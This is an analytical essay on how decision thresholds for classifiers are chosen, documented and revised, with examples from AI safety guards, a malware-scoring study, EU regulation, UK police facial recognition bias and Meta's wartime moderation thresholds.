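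A probe's error bar and a language model's can thus look alike on a chart but measure different kinds of uncertainty. The probes' bars leave out the uncertainty due to the size of the test sets, and the researchers don't report it separately. They argue that training randomness matters more, but some of the test sets seem to be small. Every rate in the results for harmless multi-turn conversations is a multiple of 1/61, so there were probably 61 of these conversations. The selected probe flagged 11.48%, or 7 of 61, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 22%. These conversations have little effect on the weighted error, but a security company would care about them a great deal.

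The error bars for the system that combines a probe with a language model have a different problem, because the researchers treat the system's error as approximately a weighted average of its two components' errors, which can't be right for this system. The selected probe's error was 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 2.04%, so any weighted average would be at least 2.04%, yet they report that the combination did better than either alone. This is possible because the probe sends the language model the prompts it is unsure about rather than a random selection.

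None of the error bars accounts for a threshold chosen on different validation data, different error weights or a change in traffic. The main results table, which a hurried reader is most likely to use, has no error bars.

### A range of cost ratios

Suppose specialists think that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 misses cause a serious, preventable injury, and a panel of users and members of the public considers one injury as bad as 100,000 false blocks. A miss is then as bad, on average, as 100 to 1,000 false blocks, and the threshold on calibrated scores falls from 0.0099 to 0.0010 across that range.

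Reporting both ends of the range is better than reporting a midpoint, because the midpoint depends on whether it is taken over the cost ratios or the thresholds. The midpoint of the two cost ratios is 550, which gives a threshold of 0.0018. The midpoint of the two thresholds is 0.0054, which is three times as high and implies a cost ratio of about 180.

If members of the panel disagree, the operators can calculate the range separately for each view:

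| False blocks as bad as one injury | Threshold if 1 in 1,000 misses causes an injury | Threshold if 1 in 100 does |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.091 | 0.0099 |
| 100,000 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |

Merging the whole table into a single interval from 0.0001 to 0.091 would hide the disagreement between the rows, which research can't settle.

A wide range matters only if the best decision changes somewhere inside it. Among the invented system's three original candidates, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, the threshold of 0.70 is best for every cost ratio from 100 to 1,000. That sounds robust, but it is partly because the alternatives are so far apart. Suppose the operators also test 0.65 and 0.75:

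| Flagging threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful caught per day | Harmless flagged per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 92% | 0.18% | 92 | about 1,800 |
| 0.70 | 90% | 0.10% | 90 | about 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 83% | 0.06% | 83 | about 600 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 adds about 57 false positives for each additional harmful exchange caught, and lowering it again to 0.65 adds about 400. Of these three thresholds, 0.70 is best only if missing a harmful exchange is between 57 and 400 times as bad as a false positive. Someone who thinks it is about 1,000 times as bad should prefer 0.65. Operators should therefore also publish results for nearby thresholds that a reasonable person might have chosen.

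### Changing the weights in MARS

Sensitivity analysis tests whether a result depends on numbers that nobody can justify exactly. Choi's points method has many such numbers. The language model assigns each behaviour it finds to one of 11 categories and rates its severity from 1 to 5. Each category has a weight, such as 2.2 for suspicious use of system functions, 1.0 for a network address, and −1.5 for a sign that the file is harmless, such as a trusted signature. The system multiplies each weight by a number that depends on severity, adds up the results, and raises an alert if the total reaches a threshold. Choi fixed the weights in advance as "engineering parameters" and gives no reason for the individual values. Choi used 197 development files to set a separate threshold for each of six models.

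Choi first varied one weight at a time, from half to one and a half times its value, and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of malicious files that raise an alert and the share of harmless files that the system labels harmless. Averaged over the six models, balanced accuracy changed most when Choi varied the weights for signs of harmlessness (3.0 points), suspicious system functions (2.5) and a general category of capabilities (2.0). No other weight changed the average by more than 1.3 points.

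Changing one weight at a time shows which weights deserve the most attention, but it can miss their combined effect. Suppose an alert requires 1.5 points and a file has two behaviours worth 1.2 points each. Halving either weight alone leaves a total of 1.8, which still triggers the alert, but halving both leaves 1.2, which does not.

Choi therefore also changed all the weights together, drawing 200 random sets in which each weight could be up to 50% higher or lower. After each draw, Choi chose the threshold again on the development files, which a fair comparison of weights requires. The middle 90% of balanced accuracy results spanned 3.7 to 8.5 points, depending on the model. The average result stayed within 2.5 points of the original for every model.

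So the weights matter, but not enormously. With the original weights, balanced accuracy averaged 79.0% on Windows files and 82.5% on Linux files. A different but equally defensible set of weights could plausibly move one model's result by several points. The two analyses aren't directly comparable, because the one-at-a-time results are averaged over models, which can hide changes in opposite directions. Choi also warns that a small change in the result doesn't prove that a category is unnecessary or its weight arbitrary.

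The 50% range also has no stated reason, and changing the weights tests only systems with the same structure. The version of MARS that Choi calls the deployed default also uses the model's confidence, adds points from fixed rules and applies fixed thresholds. When Choi compared the two versions on the same stored outputs, they gave the same label in only 49.5% of cases. With four possible labels, many of these disagreements may be between "suspicious" and "malicious". Still, the choice of formula seems to deserve at least as much scrutiny as its weights.

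A sensitivity analysis is most helpful to people who use such a system when it shows whether a decision changes. Choi reports this for the threshold. Choosing the threshold using the correct answers for the test files gave the points method an unfair advantage, but asking the model directly still had a higher balanced accuracy for all six models, by 2.2 to 16.1 points. A better threshold would therefore not have changed which method did better. The paper doesn't report how often this result held under the 200 sets of weights.

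### When the data don't resemble deployment

The same study shows that a standard check on the calibration set can greatly underestimate how much accuracy will fall on new files. Choi split the 197 development files in two, chose the threshold on one half and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. Balanced accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.7 points compared with the result on the full development set. On the separate test files, it fell by 10.6 to 18.3 points. Choi collected both sets in the same way and does not establish why the gap was so large.

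An interval also would not have shown that the test files were too easy. Among Windows files, 88% of those built for older 32-bit processors were malicious, compared with 14% of those built for 64-bit processors. A classifier that used only processor type had a balanced accuracy of 86.9%, well above the points method's average. Processor type would probably be a much weaker clue on a company's real computers.

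Operators can test specific worries. Choi, for example, removed certain clues, such as web addresses, from the evidence the models saw. The points method then raised alerts on 29.2 percentage points fewer malicious files (interval 22.1 to 36.1), and the direct method on 10.0 points fewer. The interval shows only how precisely Choi measured the effect of hiding those clues in a stored description of each file. Operators have to discuss in words how many attackers would hide the clues, and whether they could do so and still have a working program, because the interval doesn't cover either question.

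### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy, but most of these duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems, including those for law enforcement, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Systems built into regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. Police face matching is likely to fall under these rules, but a classifier that guards a general chatbot usually won't.

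In the European Commission's online edition, *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and makes providers declare that level, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. *Article 13* requires the instructions to cover any foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. Under Annex IV, the provider's technical file must give the rationale for design choices, explain why the metrics suit the system, and include test reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

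Neither article mentions confidence intervals or decision thresholds. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the Act also sets no minimum accuracy, and that "accuracy" there means how well a system does its job, not the share of correct answers. They expect the technical standards that will add detail to the Act to focus on procedure and leave value judgements to providers. In October 2026, a draft standard on accuracy and robustness was still in preparation, and the only finished standard for high-risk systems covered quality management.

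Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms' transparency reports to give indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated content moderation, and Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break these down by language. A platform can comply without publishing a threshold or an uncertainty interval.

Rules for medical tests are more specific. The EU's 2017 regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which covers tests on samples such as blood, requires manufacturers to describe in their technical files how they determined a test's cut-off, including the population they studied and the statistical method. The US Food and Drug Administration's nonbinding 2007 statistical guidance on diagnostic tests recommends 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity.

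General standards for AI are mostly voluntary. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends that organisations document their risk tolerance and how far test results apply beyond the test conditions. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, an international technical report on testing AI systems, calls for developers to justify their metrics by the risks of the model. An operator could follow all this advice without explaining why a threshold is 0.70.

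### A record for one threshold

A short record can hold the explanation. Here is one for the invented system's flagging threshold:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | Flag an exchange if its combined score is 0.70 or higher. |
| Purpose | Catch as much harm as possible while flagging about 1 harmless exchange in 1,000. Reviewers can check about 1,100 flagged exchanges a day. |
| Method | Tenth-highest score among 10,000 harmless exchanges. The team fixed this rule before scoring them. |
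| Data | Random chat traffic from September 2026. For the test, 100,000 new harmless exchanges and 200 attacks that red-teamers wrote using 50 methods. |
| Interval for the threshold | 0.65 to 0.76 |
| Error rates, with 95% intervals | False positive rate 0.10% (0.08% to 0.12%). Recall 90% (83% to 95%, from a bootstrap that resamples whole attack methods). |
| Neighbouring values | At 0.65, recall 92% and false positive rate 0.18%. At 0.75, 83% and 0.06%. |
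| Cost ratio | 0.70 is the best of these three if the ratio is between 57 and 400. The panel's range was 100 to 1,000. |
| Not tested | Languages other than English, logs of AI agents' actions, attackers who retry after a block. |
| Dissent | The weapons specialist preferred 0.65, because a miss could be as bad as 1,000 false positives. |
| Decision | The head of safeguards chose 0.70 on 12 October 2026, because 0.65 would flag about 1,900 exchanges a day and reviewers couldn't check them all. |
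| Reasons to reopen | The false positive rate exceeds 0.15% in a monthly sample, either classifier changes, red-teamers find a method that succeeds more than 30% of the time, or the number of reviewers changes. |

The entry for purpose gives a fairly mundane reason for the limit of 1 in 1,000. The weapons specialist could use that reason to argue for hiring more reviewers instead of continuing to argue about the threshold. The word "about" is deliberate, since the interval for the false positive rate extends above 0.1%. If the limit were strict, the team would have to choose a slightly higher threshold or test more examples.

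Recording the dissent keeps the next team from assuming that everyone agreed. It also lets them ask the specialist whether the figure of 1,000 reflects how often misses lead to injuries or how bad the injuries are.

On the day the team makes the decision, it should write down what would justify reopening it. After a bad week, people are likely to read the same evidence as support for whichever threshold they already preferred.

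## Changing a threshold after deployment

The record for the 0.70 threshold describes two classifiers, one month's traffic, 50 kinds of attack and a panel's view of how bad each error is. If any of these changes, the reasons for the threshold may no longer hold.

### Why a justified value lapses

The need to change a threshold arises most abruptly when a new model starts producing the score, which OpenAI warns can happen with its moderation service. If a developer blocks every message scoring above 0.8 for violence, a model upgrade could change which messages that rule blocks, even if the developer changes nothing.

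Suppose an update to one of the invented system's classifiers raises every combined score by 0.05. The threshold of 0.70 now flags what a threshold of 0.65 used to flag. False positives rise from about 1,000 a day to about 1,800, and the system catches only two more harmful exchanges. The team could undo this change by raising the threshold to 0.75. Real updates also change the order in which the classifier ranks exchanges, so no single shift undoes them, and the team has to choose the threshold again on labelled examples. A new version of the guarded chat model can cause the same problem even if the classifier stays the same, since Liu and colleagues found that a guard's calibration depends on which model wrote the response.

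Gradual changes in traffic can raise the false positive rate even if the threshold stays the same. If security questions grew from 1% to 10% of a service's harmless traffic, the false positive rate of the Gemini researchers' probe would rise from about 0.8% to 1.3%.

Attackers who find a way past the classifier are harder to notice. If the invented system's recall fell by half, it would flag about 45 fewer exchanges a day out of 1,090, and chance alone moves the daily total by about 33. Reviewers would notice that they were confirming 45 harmful exchanges a day instead of 90, but they would see the same drop if half the attackers had given up. The team has to keep testing the system with its own attacks to tell which has happened.

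Testing the classifier won't show a change in how much harm a false alarm or a missed detection does. The operators should lower the threshold if they start sending flagged exchanges to a weaker model instead of blocking them, or if the guarded model becomes more capable of helping with something dangerous.

### ClinGuard's procedure

Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, propose a procedure for setting and resetting thresholds in hospitals. They have in mind AI agents that arrange things like a patient's move to a nursing facility. A separate layer of fixed rules checks each action an agent proposes, then approves it, returns it for revision, blocks it or refers it to a person. One of its thresholds is the confidence that the layer requires before it relies on an interpretation of free text, such as a doctor's note. The procedure for that threshold has six steps:

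1. Start at a cautious default, 0.9 in their example, and run in "shadow mode", recording every verdict without acting on any.
2. Collect at least a few hundred cases for each type of task and hospital unit.
3. Have clinicians who didn't write the rules judge a sample that includes extra cases near the cut-off. Keep their disagreements on file, as evidence that a rule is unclear.
4. Have the person responsible for the task weigh unnecessary alerts against misses, choose a value and record the reason.
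5. After a review, let the system act with human approval, and monitor it. If signs of alert fatigue, such as staff overriding too many alerts, pass a set limit, return the threshold to shadow mode.
6. Start again after a material change, meaning a new task definition, a new set of rules or a new AI model.

The invented system's team could use the same steps for a classifier update. The old version would keep making the decisions while the new one scored the same exchanges. To compare their error counts, reviewers would need to label only the exchanges that one version flags and the other allows, because on the rest both versions are right or both are wrong. Wu and colleagues ask for a similar replay of stored cases before any change, after which someone must review the newly blocked cases and a named person must approve the newly allowed ones.

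Permission to change each setting is also decided in advance. No hospital unit can switch off the checks or the record of verdicts. A unit can change a threshold, but only within a declared range and with the approval of a safety and operations board. The software rejects values outside that range. The registry keeps each value with its range, the cases that support it, the reason, the approver and the date of the last calibration.

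For monitoring, Wu and colleagues use a cumulative sum, which detects a small but lasting change sooner than a daily alarm would. If *x*<sub>d</sub> is the number of flags on day *d*, μ the usual number and *a* an allowance for chance, the sum is

$$S_d = \max(0,\; S_{d-1} + x_d - \mu - a)$$

The invented system usually raises 1,090 flags a day, with an allowance of 50 and an alarm at 500. A single day with 1,400 flags adds 260 to the running sum, and each ordinary day afterwards subtracts about 50. A lasting rise to 1,240 flags a day adds 100 each day and sets off the alarm on the fifth day.

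The procedure is sensible, but nobody has shown that it produces good thresholds. ClinGuard is a proof of concept that has not yet run in live care. In a bench test of 674 proposed actions, it approved none, partly because the patient records lacked required forms, so nobody has yet measured how it handles acceptable actions. Wu and colleagues call 0.9 a conservative starting point but don't derive it, and they acknowledge that "a few hundred" cases is a working minimum. Even 300 randomly chosen cases without an error would leave an upper bound of 1% on the error rate. Shadow mode also can't show how attackers will respond to a new threshold, because it blocks nobody.

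The trigger in step 5 has its own bias. Staff notice an unnecessary alert immediately but may never learn about a miss, so their complaints tend to push a threshold in one direction. Wu and colleagues try to balance this by counting near misses too. In British policing, users instead noticed missing matches, and their complaints pushed the threshold down.

### The Police National Database

British police use the Police National Database for retrospective face recognition. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera. Software compares it with more than 19 million custody photographs and lists the people whose similarity scores reach the threshold. The Home Office, the interior ministry, commissioned tests of such software in winter 2023, according to its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*.

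*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian (Wilding and Boffey), reports that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their facial recognition software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads".

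The error rates below come from *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in a test database of about 180,000 images, and 3,914 for people whose photograph was not. The second column shows how often searches for people in the database found the right person. The others show how often searches for people not in the database returned anyone, which is always a false match.

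| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, false matches were about 100 times as common for Asian people as for white people, and about 140 times as common for Black people. These multiples are rough because the rate for white people is so low that it probably rests on a single false match, but the gap is far too large to be chance. At 0.70, the rate for Black people was about four times the rate for white people, but the difference between the two rates was 39 percentage points, up from 5 at 0.80. A police force could therefore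 make the bias look smaller by quoting ratios at a low threshold or differences at a high one.

A single threshold produces unequal error rates because the software gives higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from some groups than from others. In principle, police could use a different threshold for each group. White people have an error rate of 2.4% at 0.75, and Black people would need a threshold between 0.80 and 0.85 to have roughly the same rate. But police would have to sort suspects by ethnicity before each search, often from a poor image, and treat them differently based on that judgment. It is simpler to keep one threshold and require it to meet the error limit for the worst-affected group. With a limit of 1%, 0.85 fails because the rate for Black women is too high, while 0.90 meets the limit.

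At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches in any group, but it missed people in some groups more often than others. It found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. For Black men the figure was 83%. These differences were smaller than the differences in false matches at the lower threshold.

### Who appears on the list

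A false match directly affects the person in the custody photograph, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the submitted picture. The laboratory calculated the makeup of the top false candidates at a threshold of 0.70, assuming that the people in the submitted pictures had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as people arrested in England and Wales. Asian men would be 27% of those candidates but are only about 7% of the arrests in its figures. Black women would be 9%, compared with 1% of arrests, and white men would be 29%, compared with 69%.

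When the laboratory submitted equal numbers of pictures from each group for searching, Black women made up 37% of the false candidates instead of 9%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the submitted pictures can affect fairness more than the algorithm does.

### The evidence for the reversal

The chiefs' council had figures showing that the higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit, and a missed match can leave a violent offender free. This is a serious argument, but the figures include incorrect matches, so they don't show how many correct ones were lost.

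As a rough estimate, suppose the laboratory's rates held in practice and the higher threshold behaved like 0.90, finding 91.9% of the people who were in the database and nobody else. A match rate of 14% would then mean that about 15% of searches were for someone in the database. Under the old threshold, at most 15 of every 56 searches that returned a match could have found the right person, and at least 41 would have returned only strangers.

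Results may be quite different in police use, because the test pictures were mostly clear, while police sometimes submit blurred ones. Blur lowers the scores of correct matches too, so the higher threshold may have removed many good leads. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test one, which gives the software more chances to find a stranger who looks similar. Police could have settled the question by counting how many of the lost matches in solved cases named the right person. The documents that Wilding and Boffey quote contain no such count.

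The Home Office's defence is that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it. The chiefs' council documents show that, by November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although nobody knows how many people police had questioned by mistake. A review by the police inspectorate in November 2026 weakens this defence. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, some investigators didn't know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and officers relied on matches too heavily in a small number of cases. Inspectors also found that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which exposes more people to false matches.

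Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The people who benefited from the reversal had a say in it, but neither the people in the custody photographs nor the data protection regulator, the ICO, did. The ICO learned of the bias more than a year after the police chiefs did, and its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing.

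The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. This secrecy is hard to justify, because a suspect caught on camera can't adjust their face to score just below a known threshold.

Better software may eventually make the dispute less important. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it says has no statistically significant bias. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that an Idemia algorithm intended for a planned national service made no false matches for any group across a wide range of thresholds. In November 2026, the government also promised new laws and an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

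### Live face recognition

Police handle thresholds more openly when they use live face recognition, in which cameras scan people in a public place and compare them with a watchlist. POST, the UK Parliament's research service, counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using it in March 2026. The threshold is public. It was 0.6 at first and later 0.64, and it rests on a published test by the National Physical Laboratory. South Wales Police require "a full rationale" before anyone lowers it. (The software comes from a different company, NEC, so 0.64 on its scale isn't looser than 0.80 on the Police National Database's.)

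These arrangements require anyone who wants to accept more false matches to explain why. An officer can still lower the threshold for a good reason, such as an urgent search for a kidnapper. In the database case, by contrast, the higher threshold ended up needing justification.

Critics object that the test's sample was too small to support claims that the live system is free of bias. The laboratory tested both systems on the same faces, which came from 401 volunteers, 111 of them Black, recruited through acting agencies and the police cadets. If software makes no false matches among 111 people, the upper bound on its false match rate is still 2.7%, which is high for a camera that may scan thousands of passers-by in a day.

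The sample size matters more because the laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, a test that is easier to pass with fewer volunteers. For the database software at a threshold of 0.85, the false match rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people, but the laboratory judged the variation too small to be significant. It might well have reached a different conclusion with a larger sample. A confidence interval for the difference between groups would be more informative, because it would show how large a gap the test could have missed.

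A classifier's errors can still harm people when its threshold is published. Live facial recognition cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime. He says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. He took the Metropolitan Police to court.

### Meta's removal thresholds after 7 October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel began its military campaign in Gaza, violent and graphic posts surged on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both, lowered the score at which its classifiers remove a post automatically. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, Meta put safety first, since a lower threshold would catch harmful posts that might otherwise escape detection or that human reviewers had no time to check. The change applied to posts from Israel and Gaza in every language. It covered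 the classifier for graphic violence and, according to a companion decision by the Board, those for hate speech, incitement and bullying.

The Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, considered a video posted in the second week of November that showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza. Meta's systems removed the video and rejected the user's appeal, both without human review. Meta restored it with a warning screen after the Board took up the case.

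The Board accepted that a crisis can justify exceptional measures that are temporary and proportionate. But it found that safety concerns did not justify erring towards removing graphic posts that raise awareness of possible war crimes. It also noted that conditions had changed since early October, when attackers were using social media to broadcast their atrocities. By November, people in Gaza were documenting harm to civilians in a place that few journalists could reach, so wrongly removing a video could lose important evidence. The reason for the lower threshold had weakened, but on 11 December, nine weeks after the attack, Meta had still not restored the old levels.

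The video is limited evidence against the lower threshold, because the old threshold might have removed it too. Meta told the Board that its classifiers had given "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. The Board wrote only that the lower threshold "may have" made matters worse. To measure the effect, Meta would have had to count how many posts it removed only because of the change, and how many of those broke no rule. In an earlier case, the Board had asked Meta to publish how often human review reverses automated removals.

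Meta said it would take no further action on the video because the company had already restored it and the Board had made no recommendations, according to PBS's *Meta's Oversight Board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos*.

### From 80% to 25%

Meta also changed the threshold for hostile comments on Instagram. Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell (2023), in *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments*, a Wall Street Journal story based on internal documents, report that managers lowered the certainty required to hide a comment from 80% to 40% across the region, and then to 25% in the Palestinian territories alone. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* and the Middle East Institute give the same figures, and The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) gives the 80% and 25%. All three rely on the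 Journal, so they don't independently confirm its figures. But Meta's spokesperson explained the second cut to the Journal instead of denying it, so the figures are probably right.

If the scores were true probabilities, the thresholds imply these costs:

| Threshold | How bad is missing a hostile comment? |
|---|---|
| 80% | A quarter as bad as hiding a harmless one |
| 40% | 1.5 times as bad |
| 25% | 3 times as bad |

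Lowering the threshold from 80% to 25% implies that the harm of missing a threat, relative to the harm of hiding a harmless comment, has risen twelvefold. Some increase is plausible, because a threat may do more damage during a war. But hiding a harmless comment about the war also does more damage than hiding one about football, and it's hard to see why the relative harm of missing a threat should be twice as high for comments from Palestinian areas as for those from Israel or Lebanon.

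A rise in the odds that a comment was hostile may explain the lower thresholds, even if Meta weighed false positives against false negatives as before. Suppose the scores were accurate before the war, and those odds then rose twelvefold while the scores within each group, hostile and harmless, were distributed as before. A comment with a score of 25% would now have an 80% chance of being hostile, so Meta would still be applying its old standard of 80%. A sixfold rise would be enough to explain the cut to 40%. Ynetnews reports a five- to tenfold increase in comments, which is about the right size if it refers to hostile comments and the number of harmless ones stayed the same. If both kinds grew by the same factor, the odds didn't change and this explanation fails.

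Meta could have checked by having people who know the dialect label a few hundred comments that scored just above 25%. If about 80% were hostile, the company was applying its old standard. If only about 25% were, it had decided to hide three harmless comments for every hostile one at that score.

Meta's reason was different from both. Its spokesperson said that more comments from Palestinian areas broke the rules, so the company had to lower the threshold there to match the results elsewhere. The goal is for readers to see about as many hostile comments from one place as from another, but this doesn't limit how many harmless comments the filter hides in each. Meta set the lowest threshold for Palestinian areas even though an audit it had commissioned before the war found that its Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect.

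The misses were also unequal. The Intercept quotes the Journal's finding that Meta wasn't using its Hebrew classifier for hostile speech on Instagram comments, because Meta had too little data for the classifier to work. The classifier's threshold therefore had no effect on hostile Hebrew comments there.

Meta hid some harmless comments. The Intercept saw hidden comments that contained only three Palestinian flags, and Meta confirmed that it hid the flag in contexts it considered offensive. Human Rights Watch identified six patterns of undue censorship, each occurring at least 100 times in the cases it reviewed. Neither source shows how many of these errors came from the lower thresholds, or what share of harmless comments the filters hid.

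Meta's final update on the audit's recommendations (2025), published two years later, doesn't mention the thresholds. Meta had begun sending Arabic posts to reviewers likely to know the dialect, which should reduce errors. But it decided against tracking how much content attacks particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims, citing limited resources. In its decision on *Posts That Include “From the River to the Sea”* (2024), the Oversight Board had urged Meta to do this tracking. Without such figures, Meta can't show that a stricter threshold protects the people it should.

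### Urgent changes

Meta faced an emergency in October 2023, and waiting for a properly labelled sample would have left violent posts online. An operator in that position can still estimate what an emergency change would have to achieve.

Suppose attackers discover a trick that lowers the scores of harmful exchanges in the invented system, and the team considers cutting the threshold from 0.70 to 0.50. This would flag about 9,000 more harmless exchanges a day. The panel judged a miss to be as bad as 100 to 1,000 false positives, so the cut would have to stop between 9 and 90 more harmful exchanges a day to be worthwhile. On ordinary traffic, it stops 7 more a day. If the trick is spreading quickly, the team could reasonably act that night on a guess that the cut will stop far more than that.

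Reviewers can replace the guess with evidence within days. If they label a random 300 of the newly flagged exchanges and find none harmful, they can be 95% confident that the change stops fewer than about 90 additional harmful exchanges a day. Someone who considers a miss as bad as 100 false positives should then want the old threshold back. To persuade someone who puts the ratio at 1,000, the reviewers would need about 3,000 labels, again with none harmful, which would take roughly three days at their normal capacity. Lack of evidence is therefore an excuse for keeping the change for days, or perhaps a couple of weeks if the labels require rare expertise, but not for nine weeks.

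An operator can also make the extra errors less harmful while it waits. When Meta automatically removed copies of videos its staff had already judged to break the rules, it didn't count strikes against the users, so a mistaken removal was less likely to lead to someone losing their account. The Board thought this helped but wasn't enough. A warning screen would have done less harm than removal, but Meta's systems apparently couldn't apply one automatically to graphic videos that people shared to condemn violence.

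The chiefs' council had a weaker case for acting quickly. The new, higher threshold had cut matches by three-quarters, which was a good reason to investigate it quickly. But the council already had test results showing whom the old threshold harmed, and police forces held solved cases that could have shown how many correct matches the new one missed. The council could have restored the old threshold for only the most serious crimes while it investigated.

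The person who makes an urgent change should not be the only one who can extend it, because a team under pressure has little reason to revisit a decision that has stopped the complaints. An expiry date helps, as long as the old threshold returns automatically unless someone else approves an extension based on new evidence. If Meta had set its lower thresholds to expire 30 days after the attack, they would have ended on 6 November, shortly before the Al-Shifa video appeared.
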